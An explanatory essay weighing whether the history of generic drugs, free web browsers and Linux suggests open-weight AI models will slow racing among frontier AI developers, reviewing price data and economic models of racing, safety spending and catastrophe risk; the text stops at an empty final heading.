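# Whether the history of commoditized software and generic drugs is a guide to racing in frontier AI

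## The argument from Linux, free browsers and generic drugs

A product is commoditized when different suppliers' versions become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. This happened to memory chips, and to common painkillers once several companies could make the same tablet. Sellers then earn thin margins, because buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Some people now expect AI models to be commoditized too, and hope this will make the companies building the most capable ones race less intensely. They usually cite the free operating system Linux, free web browsers and generic drugs as precedents.

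The contest is at the frontier, the highest AI capability reached so far. A frontier developer is a company working at or near it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies build models, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer adjusts during training until the model can write text, produce code and so on. Most of the leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model, such as those released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has trained weights that anyone can download and run. Open-weight models are less open than open-source software, because the developer may keep its training data and methods private.

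The prize is whatever a developer gains by being ahead of its rivals, whether profit, power or quicker progress to the next step. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose if no rival could overtake it. Racing is narrower than competition, and it can continue unchanged even when prices collapse. Two companies that undercut each other's prices are competing, but they are racing only if the rivalry also makes them hurry development or skimp on testing.

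### The argument in three premises

Put formally, the argument runs:

1. A free equivalent removes the profit from a product.
2. Developers race for that profit.
3. Open-weight models are free equivalents of frontier models.

Conclusion: open-weight models should calm the race.

The historical cases bear mainly on premise 1, because they show what happened to prices and sales when a cheap or free equivalent appeared. Premise 2 is a claim about motive, and it has to be a strong one. If developers also want to be first to gain power, or because today's model helps them build tomorrow's, they still have a reason to hurry after the profit is gone. Premise 3 is a factual claim about AI that depends on how close the open model comes and how soon.

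Timing also matters to premise 1. Suppose a product earns its developer a profit of P a year for T years before an equivalent arrives, and a smaller profit of r a year after that. The developer's total profit is roughly P × T, plus r for each later year the product stays on sale. An equivalent can reduce that total by arriving sooner, which lowers T, or by taking more of the business, which lowers r. If it arrives late, it may take nearly all the sales and still leave the developer with a large reward for having been first.

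### Who draws the comparison

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz began a 2026 blog post by noting that Costco's store-brand ibuprofen contains the same molecule as Advil and costs 80 percent less. "AI has its generic drug moment," he wrote. His evidence was that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, cost $0.14 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 cost $1.75, and that the two scored about the same on most standard tests. The post is evidence only that people make the comparison.

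Tunguz claims that supply is getting cheaper. He argues that drug companies have two decades before copies arrive, while AI companies have weeks. He closes by asking how anyone can protect an asset that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and takes a month to copy. That is a worry about recovering the investment, and he doesn't predict that developers will slow down. His revenue figures are also hard to reconcile with premise 1. He puts 2025 revenue at $22 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic and $1.8 billion for the Chinese laboratories. He attributes the gap to price, since he thinks the Chinese companies handle at least as much usage. By his account, the cheap equivalents had spread widely and the expensive originals were still selling.

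In a 2026 essay, Tim O'Reilly, who publishes books for programmers, compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Netscape and Microsoft in the mid-1990s. Netscape and Microsoft each hoped to control the web by owning both the browser and the server, the program that sends out web pages, and each packed its server with features. Apache, an open-source server whose code anyone could read, change and pass on, stayed small and let anyone add extensions. Within a few years it was by far the most popular server.

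He says Apache won because its parts were easy to extend and swap, which has little to do with price, and he calls open weights "just table stakes" by comparison. In his account, open source "sparked an explosion of innovation" and let companies such as Google and Amazon grow outside Microsoft's control. As models become commodities, he expects competition to move to the layer above them, the information and tools that a model works with. Neither writer, then, argues that cheaper or more open supply leads to a calmer race.

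### Generic drugs

Drugs are the best-documented precedent because US law defines what counts as a copy and government agencies track prices. The company that first develops a drug is called the originator. A generic is a copy that other companies sell once the originator's exclusivity ends. Exclusivity is the period in which law or secrecy keeps copies off the market.

Until 1984, US law had no separate approval route for generic drugs. A company that wanted to sell one had to file its own full application, which since 1962 had ordinarily required clinical trials showing that the drug was safe and effective. Some companies could rely on published studies, but where none existed, they had to prove again that a chemically identical product worked. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *The Hatch-Waxman Act*, observers at the time noticed that patents on important drugs had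 expired but no generics were appearing, because approval cost too much. A 1984 court ruling, *Roche v. Bolar*, added to the delay by holding that testing a patented ingredient to prepare an application infringed the patent, so a generic company could not begin work on its application until the patent expired.

Congress responded with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, known as Hatch-Waxman after its sponsors, Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Waxman. President Reagan signed it on September 24, 1984. The act let generic companies do their testing while the patent was still in force and file a shorter application, the abbreviated new drug application, which relies on the originator's evidence of safety and effectiveness. In exchange, originators got longer patents, to make up for time lost waiting for approval, and a guaranteed period free of abbreviated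 applications.

A company filing the short form must prove that its product is bioequivalent to the original and has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route into the body. Colourings and other inactive ingredients may differ. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing* defines bioequivalence as no significant difference in how fast, and how completely, the active ingredient reaches the place where it acts, at the same dose and under similar conditions. For a simple pill, the company typically gives both versions to volunteers and measures the drug in their blood over several hours. Nobody applies such a test to AI models. When Tunguz writes that two models have the same capability under different labels, he is relying on benchmark scores, which cover only a sample of a model's abilities and don't certify that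 two models are equivalent.

Two overlapping kinds of exclusivity protect the originator. A patent lasts 20 years from filing. Separately, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, accepts no abbreviated application for five years after it approves a new active ingredient, or four if the generic company challenges a patent. A changed version of an existing drug gets three years of exclusivity if it needed new clinical trials. A later law gives twelve years to biological medicines, which manufacturers make in living cells.

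The originator typically has the market to itself for about 14 years. Tunguz's estimate of two decades is too long because the originator files its patents well before approval, so part of the 20-year patent term passes during testing. *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition* (Grabowski, Long and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 14.1 years from launch to first generic for drugs that first faced generics in 2017 to 2019, and 13.0 years for the bigger sellers. Generic companies target the bigger sellers most aggressively, and 93 percent of those drugs faced at least one patent challenge, on average six years after launch. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2020), a separate study of insurance claims, found a median of 14.4 years for new conventional drugs.

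Those averages come from academics. An official count, the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Drug Patent and Exclusivity Study Report*, covers only 25 drug applications. Among the products that had generics, exclusivity ran from about 3 to about 16 years, and the office cautions against generalizing from so small a sample. All three studies measure exclusivity only for drugs that somebody eventually copied, so the typical wait across all drugs, including those not yet copied, must be longer.

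Prices fall a long way once copies arrive, and they fall further when more companies sell them. In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, the FDA economists Conrad and Lutter (2019) studied 181 products that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017, comparing the generic's price with the brand's price just before. Based on what manufacturers received, the median generic cost 39 percent less when one company made it, 54 percent less with two, 79 percent less with four and over 95 percent less with six or more. With one maker, the price on pharmacies' invoices fell less, by 31 percent, largely because wholesalers mark up generics more than brands.

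The 95 percent figure describes a minority of cases. About one in seven of Conrad and Lutter's monthly observations had six or more generic makers, while 61 percent had only one or two. ASPE's later *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the planning office of the US health department, found smaller reductions. Using Medicare records from 2007 to 2022, it estimated that prices fall by 20 percent with about three competitors, and by 70 to 80 percent with ten or more after three years. Part of the difference probably arises because ASPE followed each drug as competitors joined, whereas Conrad and Lutter pooled different drugs, and the drugs that attract many makers tend to have large markets.

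On either estimate, a single copy does not turn a drug into a commodity. Prices for an open-weight model can also vary widely, even though any hosting company can download the weights and start selling access at once. Tunguz lists prices for DeepSeek V3 from three American and Chinese providers: $0.14 per million input tokens from DeepSeek itself, $0.21 from DeepInfra and $1.25 from Together AI. A ninefold spread for the same weights suggests that buyers were paying for something besides the model, perhaps speed, reliability or a host in their own country.

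Grabowski and colleagues found that one year after the first generic entered the market, the originator's brand kept an average of 23 percent of units sold, and 18 percent among the bigger sellers. Generics rose from 19 percent of US prescriptions in 1984 to more than 53 percent by 2004 and more than 90 percent today, according to the FDA's *40th Anniversary of the Generic Drug Approval Pathway*. In the terms used above, r is small and T is about 14 years. Premise 1 holds for drugs, with the large qualification that the law first gives the originator more than a decade of sales without a copy. These figures don't show what originators did with their research budgets afterwards.

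### Free browsers

Netscape released its browser, Navigator 1.0, in December 1994. Users could try it free for 90 days and then had to pay, and it took 75 percent of the market within four months, according to EBSCO's *Release of Netscape Navigator 1.0*. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. Its managers had considered charging for the browser as part of an add-on to Windows 95, but senior executives decided that winning users mattered more than revenue. The company never charged for it, whether inside Windows or separately.

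Internet Explorer was a rival product rather than a copy of Navigator, and at first it was poor. Its third version, in late 1996, was the first close enough to Navigator that an average user would not notice much difference. Besides charging nothing for the browser, Microsoft gave internet providers free licences and valuable placement on the Windows desktop in return for promoting it, and paid AOL, then a leading online service, a bounty for each subscriber who switched. Developing the browser cost Microsoft about $100 million a year, which it could cover from its Windows profits. Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997.

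Netscape's browser revenue also fell. *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008) reprints the company's press release of January 22, 1998, which reports that browsers and related programs sold on their own brought in about 45 percent of revenue in the last quarter of 1996, 18 percent in the third quarter of 1997 and 13 percent in the fourth. Netscape presented this as a successful move into business software and its website, and growth elsewhere does explain some of the decline in share. But for browser revenue to hold steady, total revenue would have had to reach about three and a half times its level of a year earlier, and it grew far less than that.

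All of this happened while Netscape was still charging for its browser. In the same press release, Netscape made Navigator and the standard edition of Communicator, the larger package built around it, free immediately and promised to publish the source code of the next version. CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998) reported that Netscape's share of the browser market had by then shrunk to around 60 percent. Netscape kept selling the professional edition but cut its price from $79 to $29, according to Mozilla's *Free Navigator FAQ*.

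This case is vivid but muddled evidence for premise 1. A business selling browsers shrank quickly after a free equivalent appeared. But the equivalent came from a much richer company that was also buying up browser distribution channels, so nobody can say how much the zero price alone would have shrunk the business.

### Linux

Researchers at Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, began writing Unix in 1969. AT&T licensed it to others, and by the 1980s computer makers including Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard were selling their own versions, usually with their own machines. A program written for one version often needed changes to run on another. The makers formed rival camps, each with its own proposed standard, in a dispute known as the Unix wars.

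In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that allocates memory and processor time to programs. It behaved much like Unix but contained none of AT&T's code. Together with free tools that other programmers had already written, it made a complete operating system that ran on ordinary PCs and that anyone could copy and change. Version 1.0 came out in 1994. Over roughly the next fifteen years, Linux displaced most of the commercial Unix versions on servers and technical workstations, while Windows remained dominant on desktop PCs.

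The effect on price is harder to measure than for drugs. The licence fee went to zero, but makers had usually sold Unix with expensive hardware, so customers who moved to Linux saved on both at once. Many also kept paying for support. O'Reilly recalls Bob Young, who founded Red Hat, the best-known company selling a supported version of Linux, telling him, "What we really sell to our customers is control."

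It is also unclear whether Linux made the operating system a commodity or succeeded because it already was one. InfoWorld's *How much will openness matter to AI?* gives both accounts. It credits Linux with having "commoditized the Unix wars", but also argues that Linux won because companies no longer gained an advantage by building a better kernel than their neighbours. Companies such as Google and Amazon shared the cost of maintaining Linux so that they could compete on search and cloud services. If the second account is right, premise 1 has the order wrong in this case, because the profit had moved elsewhere before the free product succeeded. The order was reversed for browsers, since Netscape had a thriving paid product when Microsoft's free one arrived.

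| | Original | Equivalent | Years between them | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Originator's brand-name drug | Generic with the same active ingredient | About 14, from launch to first generic | 39% lower with one generic maker and over 95% lower with six or more, by Conrad and Lutter's figures |
| Browsers | Netscape Navigator (December 1994) | Internet Explorer (July 1995) | Less than 1; about 2 until quality was similar | Navigator free from January 1998 |
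| Operating systems | Unix (1969) | Linux (1991) | 22; under 10 from the main commercial versions | Licence fee falls to zero; support often still paid for |

The time gaps are not strictly comparable. The 22 years between Unix and Linux overstate how long anyone had a profitable product to protect, because AT&T first licensed Unix largely to universities and the commercial versions that Linux displaced date from the 1980s. Internet Explorer appeared seven months after Navigator but did not become a serious substitute until late 1996. Only the drug figure measures the time from the first sale of the original to the first sale of a product that a regulator has certified as equivalent.

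## Why free copies might slow a race

Some formal models support the idea that free copies can slow a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, or level of skill, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

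In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival's successful AI gets 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. Enmity measures the gap between winning and losing, so a developer that would be ruined by coming second has a high e even if it likes its rivals.

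Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly has a better chance of finishing first, but it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when each team's safety is

s = µ / (e × n)

up to the maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and µ is the range of capability, which sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team settles at a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e falls to one half, both teams take full precautions. The paper also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's, and lower enmity reduces the risk there too. It lists "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to bring enmity down.

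The main argument that free copies would slow a race is that they make losing less damaging. If the loser can get the winner's technology for free, a developer has less reason to skimp on testing to avoid losing.

When every team knows everyone's capability, however, free copies don't always make the race safer. The leading team then needs only to stay ahead of the second, and its safety equals its lead divided by e. Free copies shrink both the lead and the stakes. If they halve both, safety doesn't change, so copies help only when they reduce the stakes by a larger proportion than the lead.

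### Copies and the return on the next model

Enmity covers everything a developer could lose by coming second. The historical precedents concern only profit, and the more familiar mechanism there is that companies spend less on developing things that others will copy. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) models two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser might later license or imitate. In the model, industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

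Similarly, Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a rule making it harder for developers to earn monopoly profits from their ideas could slow AI development, because the prospect of those profits is a reason to invest in research. He wasn't certain that the net effect would be slower development, since openness also spares developers from duplicating one another's work.

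A 2024 LessWrong post by jessicata, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, uses algebra to analyze a single company selling a closed model, where customers pay only for the value that model adds over the best free one. For illustration, suppose each customer values the free model at $1 a day, the company's current model at $3 and a planned successor at $5. The company earns $2 a day per customer now and would earn $4 with the successor. If the free model improves until it is worth $2, those earnings fall to $1 and $3. The successor still adds $2 a day, so the company's incentive to upgrade is unchanged.

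The result changes if the free model will overtake the company's current one. Suppose a free model worth $4 will arrive in 50 days, and the company is planning for the next 100. Without the successor, the company earns $2 a day for 50 days and then nothing, for a total of $100. With the successor, it earns $4 a day for the first 50 days and $1 a day for the next 50, for a total of $250. The successor therefore adds $150, compared with $200 if the free model did not improve. The post concludes that better open models either weaken the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. Its omissions include the possibility that open models may make closed ones easier to train.

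Some people in the industry expect this slowdown and dislike it. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures (according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), wrote a widely discussed post against open-weight models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they slow further investment in AI, and adds that OpenAI sells closed models and has an interest in the matter. Fortune's commentary *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that the United States and China could treat civilian AI as a global public good, which could weaken the arms-race narrative behind about a trillion dollars of spending this year.

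### A model of how fast developers go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), provides the most detailed support for the view that free copies would slow a race. Gan models a race that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and divides it among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes the next AI model stronger. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute. Each developer chooses a constant share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

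A larger research share brings the finish closer, but less than proportionally. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish from 18 months to about 22, partly because compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer has more compute when it reaches each stage.

Speed also raises the risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the business of all of them. Delay gives safety researchers time to learn things that protect every later model, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use longer. With Gan's numbers, the learning usually outweighs the extra exposure.

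Against this, developers have two reasons to hurry. They prefer money sooner to money later, and an early arrival improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, which comes on top of the ordinary business that every surviving developer keeps. A contest function turns arrival dates into chances of winning:

chance of winning = exp(−k × own arrival month) ÷ the sum of exp(−k × arrival month) over all developers

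Here exp is the exponential function and k measures how much each month matters to the contest. At k = 0 the winner is random regardless of arrival dates, while at very large k the first to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month, so each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three are level. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, so nobody's odds would change if everybody arrived a month earlier.

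### The racing condition

Developers in this race settle at the speed where

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

The symbols mean:

- V is the value of a month, the amount of hazard that one more month of delay would remove. Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period, and V = 1 percent means that an extra month lowers that total by 0.01.
- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a payoff loses value when it comes a month later. (It is unrelated to the r used earlier for profit after copies arrive.)
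- k is the sensitivity of the contest.
- p is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, counting both the prize and the developers' ordinary businesses. Gan writes k and p as κ and π.

The condition comes from one developer's decision about whether to arrive a month sooner. Arriving sooner gains the developer r from the earlier payoff and k(N − 1)p/N from better odds of winning. Its own research creates only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the extra hazard is V/N. The developer keeps speeding up until this extra hazard equals the gain, and multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

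Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer. Everyone then speeds up or slows down together, which puts all of V at stake and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. The discount rate is then the only reason to hurry, so the best common speed is where V = r.

With three developers, r at 0.25 percent, k at 0.075 and p at one half, the right-hand side of the racing condition is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A racing developer therefore refuses another month of delay unless that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires. Most of the difference comes from the contest, and Gan finds that the figure rises as more developers join. The table gives the results for three developers.

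| | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, with k halved | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Separate decisions, no contest (k = 0) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Even a share of 0.06 percent, which looks like a halt, can be a lot of compute when the total is growing fast. Compute that doubles every six months grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, and 0.06 percent of the final total is more than all the compute the developer had at the start.

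The second row matters for the calming view because it suggests that copies can have a large effect without ending the contest. Halving k might describe a market in which customers switch easily to a later model. Cutting the prize to a third, with k unchanged, gives almost exactly the same result, since the condition depends only on k multiplied by p.

All these figures are scenario inputs or consequences of them, not estimates of what real developers will do. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers spend 50 percent of compute on research and set k to produce that share, so k is not a market measurement.

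The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, developers with no contest spend 5.2 percent on research instead of 0.33 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, they spend more than 50 percent even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than a general forecast.

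### Publishing every finding at once

Gan's Proposition 3 is about what he calls open source in its ideal form, in which every developer publishes every capability finding immediately. Its proof has three steps.

1. All developers work from one shared frontier. Any developer's research moves it forward for everyone, so they all arrive on the same date, which depends on their average research share.
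2. Nobody can get ahead. Extra research brings every arrival date forward equally, and since only differences count in the contest, each developer's chance of winning stays at 1/N. The term k(N − 1)p disappears.
3. Each developer bears the full hazard it adds. With separate frontiers, a developer that sped up by a month gained the whole month and added only one Nth of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier, its extra research moves the common arrival date by one Nth as much as if everyone had done the same, and it moves the common hazard by one Nth too. The two fractions cancel, and Nr becomes r.

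The remaining condition is V = r, the same as under the common rule. Developers slow down to the coordinated pace without a regulator or an agreement to limit speed. The condition fixes only their average research share, so individual shares may differ.

The third step makes this argument stronger than the usual claim that copying removes the reward for winning. Its effect is clearest when the danger is modest. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan puts the value of a month's delay at 0.63 percent for developers who spend half their compute on research. Developers with separate frontiers and no contest require 0.75 percent, so they would turn down the delay, while developers who shared every finding require only 0.25 percent and would accept it.

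Even then, developers slow down only because they fear catastrophe. In Gan's model, research has no separate cost and someone still wins the prize, but with publication, going faster doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning it. A developer that saw no danger in going fast would keep doing so, however much its rivals published. Ball and the LessWrong post rely on a different motive. A company that expects a poor return on its next model may cut spending even if it thinks the technology is perfectly safe.

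### How real releases differ from the ideal

Gan himself names three differences, one of which is delay. A developer that delays publishing has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. At his value of k, waiting three months improves the developer's odds against a rival by about 25 percent, and waiting six months improves them by about 57 percent.

Private research can also restore a developer's own incentive to speed up, because any work it keeps outside the shared frontier can put it ahead. Proposition 3 assumes that developers publish all their research and provides no way to enforce this.

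Finally, published findings also reach foreign rivals, whose response Gan leaves out of the model. Restricting publication to domestic developers would require limiting foreign access, which is hard to do for anything on the open internet.

Taken together, these models imply that the calming view in its strong form needs three things:

1. Copies must be complete, so that the original developer keeps no private advantage.
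2. Copies must be immediate, so that it has no useful head start.
3. The prize must be one that copying can remove.

Meeting these conditions partly may still slow a race somewhat, as the result for half of k suggests.

Completeness requires more than open-weight releases now provide. The developers in Gan's model share their findings about how they made progress, which an open-weight release need not include. When followers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot publish a model, whatever leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic have learned but not published also stays private, and Proposition 3 does not cover a race in which only the followers publish. The LessWrong model covers that case, but in it the leader's incentive to upgrade weakens only when the free model overtakes what the leader already sells.

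The delay that matters before a free copy appears starts when the original developer has a new capability, which is before the public release. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Under some conditions both firms hold back voluntarily, and if one speeds up, its rival races to catch up. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, the firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to do so. Releasing open weights on the day a closed model launches would still be late if the closed developer had been using its model internally for months. Even a short lead can be valuable, as Bostrom noted, because the originator knows before anyone else what has become possible.

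The condition on the prize is the hardest to check, because it depends on what developers want. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work). If it goes wrong, both suffer equally whoever deployed it, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. The follower's share of the prize does, since each side rushes if the follower gets nothing, but neither gains by going first if the follower gets half.

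Tan also works out the smallest follower's share that would stop both sides from deploying before it is worthwhile for the two of them together:

share = C / (I + 2C)

Here I is the cost of the investment and C is each side's expected loss from catastrophe. If C equals I, the follower needs one third of the prize. If C is ten times I, it needs about 48 percent. Tan proposes to provide this share through a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the proceeds. Free copies could also provide it if the prize were sales revenue, because a follower with an equally good free model would take some of the business. But Tan starts by assuming that the winner gains military and economic dominance, and a copy that arrived afterwards would not reverse that. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the related argument that open models probably weaken the profit motive but can strengthen the national-security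 one.

Generic drugs come close to meeting two of the three conditions, because a generic is a nearly complete copy and the originator's prize is mainly sales revenue. But generics arrive only after a wait of about 14 years, so their history is poor evidence of how originators would behave if copies arrived at once.

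## Why free copies might leave a race as fast or speed it up

Free software arrived much sooner than generic drugs do, and it did not obviously make companies slow down. Microsoft spent heavily to develop a browser it never charged for. This is hard to explain if free copies calm a race, since the browser earned no sales revenue to race for. One rival explanation is that a free product moves profit to whatever people use alongside it. Another is that copies make being level with a competitor less profitable, which gives each company more reason to get ahead.

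### Profits move to complements

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain why large companies were paying people to write software that anyone could have for free.

Suppose a business will pay up to $100 a month for an AI model and the computers to run it on. If the model costs $60, a company renting out computers can charge at most $40. If the model is free, the company can charge up to $100, although competitors may force the price down. The company therefore gains from a free model and may pay to develop one.

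"Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," Spolsky wrote. IBM published detailed instructions for connecting parts to its personal computer, so many companies made cheap add-ins and more people bought the computer. Microsoft made sure its operating-system licence to IBM was not exclusive, so it could sell the same system to companies that copied IBM's machine. As computers became cheap, demand for Microsoft's software grew. Spolsky explained corporate support for open source in the same way. IBM was becoming a consulting business and wanted the software it advised on to be cheap. The processor company Transmeta hired Linus Torvalds to work on Linux because processors need operating systems.

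If he is right, a zero price doesn't remove the reason to improve a product, because someone is earning money from related products. Bostrom makes a similar point about ideas in general. A mining company that invents a better way to reach its own ore can profit from it even if every other mining company copies the method.

On Spolsky's account, Internet Explorer also destroyed income that Netscape had not originally planned on, which differs from the usual story of a company that lost its product to a free rival. He says that Netscape's first press release, in October 1994, described the browser as "freeware", and that the company planned to make money from server software. He adds that its managers were surprised to find they could sell the browser too.

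Spolsky himself has doubts about the Netscape example. Internet Explorer was already free when Netscape gave away its code in 1998, so it is unclear what Netscape gained by making browsers cheaper still. Spolsky suggests that it wanted to stop Microsoft from monopolizing browsers and then recovering the money through the price of Windows. But he thinks it more likely that Netscape's managers didn't understand the technology and went along with their programmers. His other awkward example is Sun, which sold computers but promoted Java, which let the same program run on any maker's machine. Sun thus helped to commoditize its own main product. Companies evidently don't always follow the logic of complements, even when it would benefit them.

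Making software free does not always make it a commodity. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and keep working. But he had not switched to the free Mozilla browser, even though it had every feature he wanted, because a keyboard shortcut he was used to worked differently there. If small differences between AI models matter as much to their users, a free model will take less business from a paid one than we would expect from their prices and test scores.

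### The software precedent without the calm

Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, applies the complements argument to open-weight models in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He gives four reasons why paid software survived the spread of free software in the 1990s, when many sellers expected their profits to vanish.

Free and paid software often had different users. Open source suited organizations that had their own engineers and wanted to inspect the code, change it or avoid depending on one supplier. Many other customers wanted a finished system with training, documentation and technical support. Taboga expects a similar division in AI, because running an open-weight model takes specialized chips and skilled staff.

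Sellers of paid software also combined it with services that were harder to copy, such as security, consulting and managed databases. An AI developer can do the same. Taboga lists what surrounds the model in a finished service:

- software that prepares the model's instructions and handles its mistakes
- tools such as a web browser
- a supply of current information
- the computers that run the model
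- contractual promises about reliability and data

Publishing the weights gives a competitor none of these.

Total demand grew as well. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, whose new businesses bought databases and computing services. Finally, companies that had sold closed software adopted open-source software. Microsoft, once publicly hostile to Linux, came to support it on its cloud service. Amazon built a business on open-source programs it didn't own, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free competitor to its main database.

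Taboga concludes that open source pushed sellers of closed software to keep innovating, and that innovation did not stall. If so, the history that people cite as a reason to expect less racing suggests that competition would continue. But he gives no measure of innovation before and after free software spread, and his historical section cites only a Wikipedia article. The four mechanisms plausibly explain why profits survived, but they are weaker evidence about how fast companies worked, and they don't address whether anyone cut corners on safety.

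He adds two qualifications. Volunteers did much of the early work on open-source software, whereas companies spend heavily to train open-weight models and release them for strategic reasons. Also, some sellers of the displaced products did lose money, because profit moved elsewhere in the industry.

Strategic reasons can change. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a developer that chooses both its price and its openness before a rival's model appears. Openness makes the developer's model easier for a business customer to adapt, which brings in revenue now, but it may also help that customer to switch later. The developer's best choice depends on how much the customer learns from experience with its particular model:

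- If the customer learns little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high price and lets the customer leave.
- If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the high price but restricts openness so that the customer stays.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its price and opens up again, though only partly.

The November 2026 version of the paper gives examples of companies releasing and withholding model weights. Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges to run the models for customers. Meta released weights for its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed. A company that gives away a model to sell something else may stop when doing so is no longer profitable.

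The effect on racing depends on whether a company needs the best model to sell the complement. A company that rents out computers can earn money from whichever model its customers prefer, so it has little need to be first with its own. But a company selling a coding assistant built on its own model may lose customers as soon as a rival's model writes better code. It still has to race to improve the model, even though the profit has moved to the assistant.

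### The gain from getting ahead

The complements argument does not cover the size of the incentive to improve the copied product. Economists measure that incentive as the difference between the profit a company earns when it is level with its rival and the profit it would earn if it innovated and got ahead.

Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year when level with its rivals and $10 billion when leading, so getting ahead is worth $6 billion a year. Free copies of the current product then cut those profits to $1 billion and $8 billion. The developer earns less in both cases, but getting ahead is now worth $7 billion a year.

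The result reverses if copies also catch up quickly with each new lead. If a lead lasts two sevenths of the year, or about three and a half months, the developer earns at an annual rate of $8 billion during the lead and $1 billion for the rest of the year. Its profit for the year is $3 billion, only $2 billion more than if it had stayed level.

| | Profit when level | Profit from getting ahead | Gain |
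|---|---|---|---|
| No free copies | $4 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Free copies of the current product | $1 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| The same, with each lead lasting 3.5 months | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |

In this example, copies strengthen the incentive only if a lead lasts more than six sevenths of a year, or just over ten months. If the lead is shorter, copies weaken the incentive, and the calming view is right on that point.

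The LessWrong calculation described earlier never produced a stronger incentive, because it assumed that a better free model reduces a company's earnings by the same amount whether or not the company has upgraded. Here the free copy takes $3 billion from a company that is level with its rivals and $2 billion from one that is ahead. The disagreement is therefore about whether customers will still pay well for the best model when the second best is free.

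### A little copying and a lot of copying

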